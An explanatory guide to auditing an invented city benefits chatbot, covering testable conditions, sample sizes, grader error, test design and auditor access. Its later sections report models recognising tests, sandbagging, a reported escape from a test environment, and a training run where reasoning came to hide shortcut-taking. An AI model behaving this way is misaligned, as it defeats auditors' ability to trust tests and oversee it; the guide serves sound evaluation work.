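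A recorded yes can come from someone who didn't read the question or felt they had no alternative. The auditor could ask a few test users afterwards what they thought they had agreed to. Their answers would show whether the wording is clear, but not whether someone who urgently needed food felt free to refuse.

### Process, behaviour and outcome

Most of these conditions concern what the chatbot or the people behind it do in a defined situation. A group could also write conditions about the vendor's processes or what eventually happens to residents.

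| Type | Example for the invented chatbot | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The vendor retests the affected answers within a day of a rule change | Covers the periods between audits | The vendor can follow the procedure and still miss errors |
| Behaviour | The chatbot explains both cases correctly for 95 of 100 rules | Tests the service directly before residents rely on it | Test questions may differ from real ones |
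| Outcome | Fewer eligible residents lose food benefits over missed deadlines | Measures what people care about most | Other causes can change the result, and it takes months to appear |

Outcome conditions could unfairly fail the vendor for changes it did not cause, though they have some appeal because a correct answer does little good if the resident still goes hungry. Missed deadlines might fall because of a new reminder letter or rise because of a staff cut. Tracing individual residents from chatbot to application could separate these causes, but the department would have to link private conversations to case files, which the chatbot's scope rules out.

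The group should base its main pass-or-fail decisions on behaviour and use process to cover what happens between tests. Outcomes can help check the conditions themselves. If the chatbot keeps passing while caseworkers meet a growing number of people who gave up after a wrong answer, the group should suspect that its test questions no longer resemble the ones residents ask.

### How IEEE CertifAIEd breaks down a value

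IEEE, the engineering association, turns values into requirements differently in its certification programme, CertifAIEd. Expert volunteers list factors that promote a value, called drivers, and factors that work against it, called inhibitors. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* has six drivers, including clear operations and users' awareness that they are dealing with AI. Its three inhibitors are behavioural obfuscation, concern with liability and protection of trade secrets. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* has five drivers and three inhibitors, and came out of 16 workshops. Both documents carry a notice that they are not IEEE standards.

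Each factor has requirements, parties responsible for meeting them, evidence those parties must produce, and a score from 1 to 5, with 3 as the usual pass mark. For example, one driver of accountability, which concerns how users interact with the system, requires that users can opt out. The suggested evidence includes a way to speak to a human operator.

Listing the inhibitors is the best part of this method because it makes a group consider why well-meaning organisations fail. In the invented case, the department saves money when eligible people give up, which inhibits correct answers. If the vendor's pay depended on how many conversations ended without a caseworker, that would inhibit access to a human. Considering either inhibitor could lead the group to a condition it would otherwise have missed.

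The scoring is less convincing because a score of 3 means "Meets baseline requirements", but for most factors the documents do not give a measured result that separates a 3 from a 2. Two assessors could disagree about whether a button marked "speak to a person" is enough if residents wait half an hour after pressing it. IEEE allows a different scale for each requirement and adaptations for particular sectors, so a benefits version could include the ten-minute limit. These two documents also cover only the top level of criteria, and the lower levels may be more specific.

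Some of the suggested evidence is weak. One inhibitor of accountability is "rubber stamping", or meeting the letter of an ethical requirement but not its spirit. The suggested evidence that a company isn't doing this includes organisational charts, annual reports and minutes of board meetings, which a company that rubber-stamps its ethics policy could easily produce. The list also includes questionnaires from outside parties, which would be harder to fake. For transparency, an absence of related court cases counts as evidence, but residents rarely sue over a wrong answer if they don't know it was wrong.

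The accountability document comes closest to testable conditions where it covers errors. It requires an organisation to measure how many incidents occur, how serious they are, and how quickly it can carry out its emergency response. A city could add a limit, such as two hours to take a wrong answer offline after confirming the error.

### Requirements for robustness audits

A chatbot that passes a test could later fail it because a resident misspells a word or the developer changes the model. Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or operating conditions change. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) sets out 44 requirements for methods of auditing robustness, called "meta-requirements" because they apply to the audit method rather than directly to the AI system.

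Under the first, auditors state what they measure, how, under which conditions, and what result is acceptable. This covers the middle of the eight-step procedure. Under another, they define the system's boundary, the disturbances they will test and any exclusions. For the eligibility condition, the group might specify misspellings, questions split over several messages, and text pasted from an official letter. The chatbot would have to meet the same limits with these inputs as with clean ones.

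A third requirement is to measure trade-offs. If the vendor adds a filter that blocks doubtful answers, wrong answers may fall while unanswered questions rise, so the auditor should count both before and after the change. Owotogbe and colleagues also want thresholds to suit the domain, since the consequences of failure differ, but they do not supply the thresholds, so a city would still have to choose them.

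The researchers drew 43 of the requirements from 74 studies and asked practitioners to rate them. The 44th, on dependence on outside suppliers, came from two practitioners' comments. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but this is modest evidence because only 128 of the 1,720 people invited gave usable responses. Of those respondents, about 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. They are a sensible checklist for people designing an audit, but meeting all of them would not prove that the audit works.

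Among the 16 categories of requirements, engagement with stakeholders and independent auditors received the least support, though 76% is still a large majority. The people who carry out technical audits may care less about involving others than about having clean data and compatible tools, but deciding who takes part also affects who sets the values.

### Who should set the values

AI developers often try to match a system's behaviour to people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong target. Preferences change, and people adapt them to what is available. Residents who are used to waiting two hours on the phone might give a poor chatbot high marks, so a satisfaction survey would be a bad way to set the chatbot's standard.

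"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role. It argues that developers already do something similar when they ask human raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, because the raters judge the answer against a standard for assistants rather than by what they would personally enjoy reading. For systems that affect many people, the paper proposes that those people negotiate the standards, which should be justifiable to each of them "on grounds that none can reasonably reject".

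Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that, instead of taking a majority vote, it may be better to give more weight to the people a failure would hurt most, because this is fairer and because those people often know more about the harm. If most raters overlook a form of discrimination, averaging their judgements will miss it too. Their argument supports giving benefit recipients real power over the chatbot's conditions, not just a comment form. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the same argument and adds that the documents governing AI models should justify the standards for each role through fair deliberation.

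The main objection to letting a standards body do this work is that it lacks democratic authority. Residents did not elect its members and cannot vote them out. Companies can pay staff to attend its meetings for years, while a single parent with two jobs cannot keep attending. Even a technical-looking limit, such as 2 in 100, is a decision about how many eligible people a public office may turn away.

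A standards body can answer part of this objection by publishing its reasons, consulting the people affected and leaving thresholds to elected bodies. In the invented case, it would define the event, the measure and the test, and the city council would choose the limit. It could also explain the effect of each limit so that council members can debate the choice without understanding language models. If eligible residents asked the chatbot 5,000 questions a month, a limit of 2 in 100 would allow up to 100 wrong refusals. A limit of 1 in 100 would allow up to 50, but might cost more or require the chatbot to decline to answer more questions.

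This division of work is sound, but the standards body still makes some political decisions. Deciding whether "you may not qualify" counts as a refusal could change the result more than moving the limit from 2 to 1. A council may also prefer a lenient limit because it pays for the service, and residents who are not citizens may have no vote. The standards body should therefore publish the definitions it rejected as well as those it chose, and pay benefit recipients for their time. Its authority is easiest to defend while a city can reject the standard. Once a law or a major funder makes the standard compulsory, an elected body should approve the definitions too.

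The people affected may also disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms people would hypothetically accept, that groups could often run separate systems, and that parties have reason to agree at least on minimum safety standards. The first two don't help much here, because a standards body should not guess what residents would accept when it can ask them, and residents cannot choose a different benefits office. The third is more useful, because landlords, tenants, caseworkers and budget officials could probably agree that a service must not invent an appeal deadline, even if they never agree on what makes a service good.

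### Values that resist testing

Some values lose so much when turned into a pass-or-fail condition that a standards body should not claim to have captured them. Manipulation is one example, because the same words can be helpful or manipulative. "Apply by Friday" is good advice if Friday is the deadline and improper pressure if it isn't. Checking for accuracy would not catch every case, since a chatbot could discourage people from appealing by telling them only accurate facts about how long appeals take. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate influences on what people want from illegitimate ones.

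IEEE classes attempts to deceive or manipulate people as behavioural obfuscation. Its requirement is to log behaviour that may affect third parties, avoid covering it up and disclose any obfuscation, so a company that does not see its design as manipulative may have nothing to disclose. The group could instead ban specific tactics, such as inventing deadlines, posing as a human or arguing against an appeal that the rules allow. An auditor could phrase "I want to appeal" in 50 ways and check that every reply gives the steps and the correct deadline. A vendor could still pass while using a manipulative tactic that the group had not thought to ban.

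Dignity is also difficult to measure, because people experience the same treatment differently. IEEE mentions it in its definition of ethical accountability, but none of the requirements in that document measures it. Wallach and colleagues show how to measure a small part of it, using text that demeans social groups as their example. They choose the groups, identify patterns such as comparing people to animals, objects or diseases, and count how often each pattern appears. They also ask who should count, since linguists may recognise the patterns more reliably, while members of the groups have experience of them.

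For the benefits chatbot, the list might include suggesting that an applicant is lazy or assuming that a mistake on a form is fraud. A group of current and former recipients could help write the list and judge the replies. A chatbot could avoid everything on the list and still humiliate a woman by politely asking her to describe her partner's violence for the third time. Recipients should therefore be able to report humiliating replies that the list doesn't cover, and the group should then add them to the list.

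Slow social effects are the hardest to test because they may not have appeared by the time of the audit. IEEE's accountability document warns that people may come to rely too much on AI systems and challenge them less. In a benefits office, new caseworkers might learn the rules from the chatbot and be unable to notice its errors. The department might also cut its phone line because fewer people call, leaving those who cannot use the chatbot with nobody to ask.

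No test before launch can show that these things won't happen. The city could still require an annual exercise in which caseworkers answer difficult questions without the chatbot, and publish the results along with the number of appeals. It could also require the department to keep the phone line fully staffed for the first two years, so that residents have an alternative if the chatbot turns out to be a mistake.

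## Designing tests and setting sample sizes

The invented eligibility condition lets the chatbot wrongly turn away no more than 2 of 100 eligible residents. A chatbot that makes more errors than this can still pass a test by luck, if the test happens to include few of the questions it gets wrong. Before testing starts, the auditor therefore has to work out how many questions are needed for a pass to be good evidence that the chatbot meets the limit.

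### How many passes a low failure rate requires

The simplest calculation is for a test with no failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer 1% of the time. If its answers are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next, the chance of n right answers in a row is 0.99ⁿ. The auditor wants a run so long that this chatbot would complete it less than 5% of the time. Solving 0.99ⁿ < 0.05 gives n > ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99), which is about 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 right answers in a row.

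If a chatbot passes 299 tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is under 1%. This means that a chatbot with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 tests less than one time in twenty. Showing a rate under 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 passes without a failure. An auditor can estimate the upper limit on the failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of tests, so 300 passes without a failure give a limit of about 1%.

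Even one failure makes the test much longer.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | With 1 failure | With 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Under 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The auditor has to choose the number of questions and the number of failures allowed before the test. Suppose an auditor plans to ask 299 questions and pass the chatbot only if it never fails, but sees one failure and extends the test to 473 questions, allowing no more failures. A chatbot with a 1% failure rate would pass at one of the two stages more than 7% of the time, so the auditor could no longer claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

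The eligibility condition is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot that wrongly turns away 2 of 100 eligible residents meets the limit, but its true rate of wrong refusals could be as high as about 6%. The next table shows how often chatbots of different quality would pass this test and a longer one that allows 12 wrong refusals in 1,000 questions.

| True rate of wrong refusals | Chance of passing with 2 allowed in 100 | Chance of passing with 12 allowed in 1,000 |
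|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 79% |
| 2% | 68% | 4% |
| 4% | 23% | Almost none |

On the short test, a chatbot twice as bad as the limit passes nearly a quarter of the time. If its vendor could try four times with fresh questions, the chance of at least one pass would be about 65%. A standards body should therefore limit retakes and make the auditor report every attempt.

The longer test catches bad chatbots far more reliably, but it also fails a chatbot with half the permitted error rate about one time in five, and a vendor could reasonably complain about that. The choice depends on who should bear the risk of an unlucky result. In a benefits office, a wrong pass does more harm than a wrong fail, because the vendor can improve its chatbot and retake the test. The extra work is also manageable, since grading 1,000 replies at three minutes each would take a caseworker 50 hours.

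### Utah's prescribing pilot

Small pilots can rule out much less than people may assume. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it reaches them. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates.

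If the physicians found no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 clean cases, it could be as high as about 0.6%. These bounds may be good enough for minor errors, such as choosing a cream that is slightly too weak, but not for rare, serious harm. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the physicians would have a 90% chance of seeing no such case in the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none in 500.

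To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If physicians disagreed with 5 of 100 prescriptions, the system would meet the agreement target even though the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Nolla also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Calculating a bound from that figure would also require the number of cases. Agreement is an imperfect substitute for correctness, because a busy physician may accept a suggestion that they would not have made.

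It helps that Nolla's system can choose only from preapproved treatments. An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If reviewers found no errors, these samples would bound the overall error rate at about 1.2% and 0.3%. Although those bounds sound better than Nolla's, 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one patient per drug, so a clean result would reveal almost nothing about any particular drug.

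Utah's gradual approach is still sensible, because it keeps the number of patients small while the evidence is thin. The last stage can also add to the evidence. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and a physician reviewed a random 100 each month, the chance of finding no errors would be 37% after one month but only 5% after three. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company to share de-identified patient data with vetted outside auditors for "statistical validation". These auditors should report both the number of errors they find and the largest error rate consistent with the data.

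### Repeated questions count for less

All these calculations assume independent tests. An auditor who asks the benefits chatbot the same question ten times does not get ten independent results, because a chatbot that gets a rule wrong once will often get it wrong again.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 when a repeat is as informative as a new scenario and 1 when every repeat gives the same result. Suppose an auditor writes 100 scenarios and runs each one 10 times, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario. The 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 270 independent tests, which is 1,000 divided by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7. More repeats of the same scenarios would add little, since even an unlimited number could not raise the total above 333.

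A vendor could therefore announce 1,000 runs without a failure and still fall short of the 299 tests needed to claim a failure rate under 1%. The figure of 270 is approximate, because the formula describes the precision of an average. An auditor who saw no failures would also have no data to estimate the correlation. The cautious choice is to count only the 100 scenarios, which bounds the failure rate at about 3%.

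*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) provides evidence on how AI models behave when given the same task repeatedly. In the study, Google researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, with small changes in wording or layout within each family, and each model answered every question six times.

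The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers. By this measure, the five models averaged 85.8%. Small gaps between models in single-try accuracy also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

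Repeating a question can add little information. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries. If the tries had been independent, the second figure would have been about 91.5%, so the model mostly failed the same questions each time. Changing the question was more informative, because the correlation between results on the four questions in a family was only 0.09 to 0.20 among the top 12 models. At those correlations, 100 scenarios with 10 versions each would provide about as much information as 360 to 550 independent tests.

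An auditor with a limited budget should write new scenarios first, then new versions of them, and use repeats sparingly. Some repeats are worthwhile because run-to-run inconsistency accounted for roughly half of the shortfall in consistency across all 18 models. The group writing conditions for the benefits chatbot could require it to explain a rule correctly in response to four wordings of a question, each asked twice, before it passes on that rule. This would test whether two neighbours who describe the same problem differently would both get a correct explanation.

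The percentages themselves don't apply to a benefits office, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. Even on text-only families, though, the top nine models were only 83% to 97% consistent.

Developers often let customers choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and less reasoning costs less. When the researchers in the same experiment reduced this setting on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency on arithmetic and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A vendor could pass the test on an expensive setting and then give residents a cheaper one, so the scope statement should specify the setting.

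### What an accuracy score refers to

An accuracy score can describe a model's performance on the test questions alone or on the wider set of questions they represent. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces statistical guidance published in February 2026, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain, because a different selection of questions might have produced a different score. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

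If the hypothetical department's rulebooks contain exactly 100 eligibility rules, an auditor can test them all. The choice of rules then adds no sampling error, though residents may still phrase their questions differently from the test. If the rulebooks contain 2,000 rules, the auditor has to choose 100 at random and account for sampling error. The condition should state whether the auditor will report a result for every rule or an estimate based on a sample.

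NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which separate variation between questions from variation on the same question. In its examples, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. Compared with their results on the logic problems, their results on the table problems varied less on the same problem but more from one problem to another.

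A chatbot that scores 95% might get five rules wrong for everyone, or every rule wrong for one resident in twenty. In the first case, the vendor can look for five faulty passages in the rulebooks. In the second, correcting the rulebooks probably won't help, and the vendor may need a different model or a check on every reply. Distinguishing these cases requires a statistical model that makes more assumptions than a simple average, so a small city would probably need a statistician.

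NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft is intended partly for deployers, so both a benefits department and an AI laboratory could use it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make reliability a goal of evaluation alongside accuracy, and the results from *Humanity's First Exam* support that.

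NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) may be more useful for designing a test around one service. It sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. Like the other drafts, it is voluntary, and NIST was still collecting comments on it in October.

### Comparing two languages

The invented condition on language requires the chatbot's accuracy in Spanish and English to differ by no more than 3 in 100 rules. A test of 100 rules is too small to enforce this fairly. If the chatbot were truly 95% accurate in both languages and the two sets of results were independent, luck alone would produce a larger gap about a quarter of the time.

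To tell 95% accuracy from 90%, an auditor needs about 430 cases in each language. This assumes a two-sided test with a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and an 80% chance (the test's power) of finding one that does. The calculation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the gap. Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. With only 100 cases in each language, the auditor would miss the five-point gap about three times in four.

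Asking the same questions in both languages lets the auditor compare them with fewer questions. Suppose the chatbot answers 6% of questions correctly only in English and 1% correctly only in Spanish, and gets the same result on the rest in both languages. The auditor would then need about 220 pairs of questions. This is a good reason to translate the eligibility questions, as the invented condition requires, instead of writing a separate set.

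An auditor who finds no gap between languages has not shown that the service is equal, because the sample may have been too small to detect one. To show that accuracy in Spanish is less than three percentage points below accuracy in English, the auditor needs about 650 cases in each language, assuming true accuracy is 95% in both and the test has 80% power and a one-sided 5% significance level. A city that can't test that many cases should report that it found no large gap and should not call the service equal.

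### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Two numbers describe how reliably an AI model grades a chatbot's answers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the model marks as wrong, and specificity is the share of right answers that it marks as right.

Suppose a grader has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and it fails 4% of the benefits chatbot's answers. The true failure rate is then about 2.6%. In 10,000 answers, about 256 would be wrong, and the grader would catch 205 of them. It would also fail 2% of the 9,744 right answers, or 195. In total, the grader would fail 400 answers, or 4%, and almost half of those would be false alarms.

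An auditor can go from the measured rate to the true one by subtracting the false-alarm rate and then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate:

(4% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) ≈ 2.6%

The correction can also raise the estimated failure rate. If the same grader failed 20% of answers, the true failure rate would be about 23%, because the wrong answers it missed would outnumber its false alarms.

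When failures are rare, the correction depends heavily on the grader's specificity, which is hard to estimate. Suppose caseworkers check the grader on 100 right answers and it wrongly fails 2. Its true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. If that rate were 0.2%, the chatbot's failure rate would be about 4.7%, but if it were 4% or more, false alarms could account for every failure the grader reported. A vendor that reported only the corrected figure of 2.6%, without this range, would make its chatbot look more thoroughly tested than it was.

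Caseworkers could avoid most of this problem by reviewing every answer that the grader fails, which would be about 40 in a test of 1,000. They should also review a random sample of the 960 passes. Only about 5 of those would be wrong, however, so a sample of 100 would more likely than not contain no errors.

Kelly and colleagues checked their grader by having a second AI model review one response for each failed combination of question and model. It judged that about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been right. This suggests that the grader rarely fails correct answers, but a review of failed answers cannot detect wrong answers that the grader passed, which are the more dangerous errors in a benefits office.

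An auditor should also check the grader's accuracy separately in each language. A grader that marks more correct answers as wrong in Spanish than in English could make an equal service look unequal, and one that misses more errors in Spanish could hide a real gap in service.

### Real use, scripted cases and attacks

Auditors can take test cases from residents' real conversations, write them in advance, or have experts try to make the system fail. Each source supports a different kind of claim, so the number of tests means little unless readers know where the cases came from.

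| Source of cases | How the auditor gets them | A claim they support | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real use | Draws conversations at random from a set period | "About 3% of answers in March were wrong" | Rare dangers, and people who never used the service |
| Scripted cases | Writes questions with known right answers | "The chatbot correctly explained 96 of these 100 rules" | Questions that nobody thought to write |
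| Adversarial tests | Has experts try to cause a failure | "This attack works", or "none of these attacks worked" | How often the system fails in ordinary use |

Only the random sample can directly show how often residents get wrong answers, and only if the auditor chooses the conversations. These conversations are often harder to grade, because a resident who asks "do I qualify?" may never mention the fact that decides the answer. The sample may also include too few rare but important conversations. If 2% of 5,000 monthly conversations mention eviction, a random sample of 300 would contain about six. It would be better to review all 100 and report the result separately.

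Scripted cases avoid the grading problem and can cover a rule that comes up once a year. But their average score can mislead, because an unusual rule counts as much as one that residents ask about every day. An auditor could weight each rule by how often it comes up and set a separate limit for errors that would cause someone to lose their home.

Adversarial tests can prove that a failure is possible but cannot rule one out, even after a thousand unsuccessful attacks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network that works on AI evaluation, excludes adversarial testing from its guidance on automated evaluations. This is sensible because an expert who changes tactics after each attempt is not drawing a random sample.

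KPMG's certificate for aIQ Capture, the agent that interviews its staff, shows why buyers need these details. KPMG (2026) announced that the platform went through more than 900 technical tests, on scenarios including hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads). A KPMG principal told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

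This is useful evidence that outsiders tried to break the system in many ways and did not find a severe weakness, but it does not provide a failure rate. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests for each risk, the number the system failed, or the criteria for passing. A system with no major failures could also still have minor ones.

If all 900 tests had been independent, randomly chosen checks for hallucinations, and the system had passed every one, the upper bound on its hallucination rate would have been about 0.3%. Splitting the tests evenly among five risks would leave 180 for each and raise the bound to about 1.7%. If the testers had written 30 scenarios and tried 30 versions of each, the evidence might be weaker still. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of distinct scenarios and the number of failures for each risk.

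### Tuning a system to the test

A vendor can tune its chatbot to a test without intending to cheat. Engineers fix the errors they can see, so if they have a published test of 100 questions, they will fix the chatbot's wrong answers to those first. After a few rounds, the chatbot may score 99% on the test but answer residents' other questions no better than before.

One remedy is to keep the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of their 544 questions private and published the rest. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests volunteers' AI models in an isolated environment, on data the developers have not seen (NIST, 2026). The programme began with image analysis, so it cannot yet help a city buying a benefits chatbot.

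A city would find it harder than NIST does to keep its test questions secret. The vendor runs the chatbot, so every question ends up in the vendor's records when the auditor asks it. The auditor therefore has to replace the questions after each test, which costs money and makes results harder to compare from year to year. If the score falls from 95% to 92%, the chatbot may have become worse or the new questions may be harder. To find out which, the auditor could give both sets of questions to an unchanged copy of the old chatbot.

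Secrecy also prevents the public from finding mistakes in the questions. A panel of caseworkers and benefit recipients could check them in confidence, and the auditor could publish each set once it is no longer in use. If the chatbot did much better on these old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, the auditor should suspect that the vendor had tuned it to the old test. But detecting a gap between 95% and 90% would take about 430 questions of each kind, as it does when comparing two languages.

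### Models that recognise a test

Secret questions don't help if a system can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduce pollution until the test was over. An AI vendor could do something similar, for example by sending questions from the auditor's account to a better model.

A language model might also behave differently when questions look like a test, even if nobody programmed it to. Test questions are often unusually tidy. For example, a test might cover 100 benefit rules in alphabetical order, but a real resident is unlikely to ask about them that way. If the model has learned during training to answer such questions more carefully, its test score will be better than its everyday performance.

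Concern about how models behave during tests has grown since OpenAI models reportedly escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the incident strengthened calls for more realistic test environments that give models fewer chances to manipulate the evaluation. Using an isolated laboratory can make tests easier to keep secret but harder to make realistic, since residents do not use the chatbot there.

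The auditor could test the benefits chatbot by sending questions through the public website from ordinary phones, at different times of day, and copying the spelling and rhythm of real messages. Former recipients could hold some of the conversations. These steps would make the test harder for the chatbot to recognise, but a capable model might still detect patterns that people miss, and the auditor could not easily rule this out.

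Sampling real conversations after they happen is a stronger remedy because the chatbot has no test to detect. An auditor with access to live records can compare the error rate in real conversations with the rate on scripted questions about the same rules. A large difference would be a warning sign that the chatbot behaves differently when tested, though real questions may simply be harder. The main drawback is that residents will already have received any wrong answers the auditor finds. The department could reduce the harm by starting with a few hundred residents and having caseworkers check each reply before it goes out, much as Utah does with its first patients. This would slow the replies, and the chatbot might behave differently once the checks stopped, so the sampling would have to continue after that.

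All of these methods can miss very rare behaviour. If the chatbot revealed a resident's details in one conversation in 100,000, an auditor who read 3,000 random conversations would have a 97% chance of missing the problem. For harms that rare and serious, the department should rely on limits built into ordinary software, such as blocking the chatbot's access to case files so that it cannot reveal what is in them.

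## Obtaining evidence the auditor can rely on

An auditor can sample real conversations only if someone hands them over. In the invented case, the vendor holds the chatbot's logs, the department holds the caseworkers' transfer records, and the developer holds the model. The city should specify in the contract what the auditor may see, because a vendor that expects a bad result has a reason to refuse access later.

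### Five kinds of access

The table lists the kinds of access, from easiest to hardest to obtain, and the claims about the invented chatbot that each could support.

| Access | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The chatbot gives a particular wrong answer, or a caseworker doesn't pick up | How often this happens to residents, and why |
| Test account | The error rate on a set of test questions, in English and Spanish | Whether residents get the same system |
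| Logs and configuration | The error rate in real use, transfers without consent, waiting times, the version in use | Whether the records are complete |
| Internal documents and staff | Who approved a release, and what the vendor knew about errors | How the chatbot behaves |
| Model internals | Whether the model is holding back during tests | Faults in the rulebooks, the search and the caseworkers' response |

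An auditor can use a system as a member of the public would, without anyone's cooperation. Reporters needed only this kind of access to show that New York's MyCity chatbot gave illegal advice. This approach also tests the whole process a resident goes through, including the wait for a caseworker. But the auditor sees only the system's reply, so they can't tell whether an error came from the model or from an outdated page it drew on.

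A test account lets the auditor send a thousand questions automatically, and it may also come with controls that the public doesn't have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI developers, recommends that even the most basic audit include access to several versions of a model and the ability to turn its safety filters on and off. If the benefits chatbot gave good answers only with its filter on, the city would know to treat any change to the filter as serious. The drawback is that the vendor knows which account belongs to the auditor.

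The auditor needs logs to check the conditions on consent and waiting times, because these cover what happened to real residents over a month. To test whether the logs are complete, the auditor can hold 60 conversations through the public website and then look for them in the logs. If 5% of conversations were missing at random, the chance of finding all 60 would be less than 5%. But a vendor that wanted to hide failures would delete the conversations that went badly, so the 60 should include some that go badly.

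Documents and interviews are the main evidence for conditions about process, such as a requirement to retest answers within a day of a rule change. They are also a good source of leads. For example, a caseworker may have noticed months ago that the chatbot gets one rule wrong for students.

Model internals include the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers examine them for signs of behaviour that ordinary questions don't reveal, such as deliberately doing badly on a test. In the invented case, only the developer could grant this access, and checking the five conditions doesn't require it, so the city would do better to spend its money on reading more conversations.

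### Records of actions and written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like ideal evidence because it seems to show an auditor why a chatbot turned a resident away. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance for banks suggests logging the chain of thought for some systems.

AIUC objected to this in its response to the Board. The draft's own annex acknowledges that displayed reasoning may not reflect the steps a model took, so a log of it can give false assurance. Storing it can also create risks to privacy, security and trade secrets. AIUC recommends keeping execution records instead, which show:

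- what went in and what came out
- the documents the system retrieved
- each use of a tool, with its settings and result
- the identities and permissions the system used
- the decisions of any automatic checks, and any human approvals, overrides or exceptions
- the actions that followed and their consequences

Suppose the invented chatbot tells a tenant that the deadline for an appeal has passed. Its written reasoning might sensibly apply a 30-day limit. The execution record would show that the search had returned last year's page and that the limit is now 60 days, so the vendor could fix the search. If the search had returned the right page and the model had misread it, the record would show where the error occurred but not why. AIUC would allow reasoning summaries as a supplement if auditors treat them as "unverified explanations".

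An accident at Google shows how written reasoning can become less informative without anyone intending it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

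An auditor who counted admissions in the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was probably growing. In a comparable run where the scoring excluded the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google studied one small training run that was not part of any product, so the percentages don't apply to other models. A city's vendor is unlikely to know whether the developer of its model ever made the same mistake, which makes it hard for an auditor to check.

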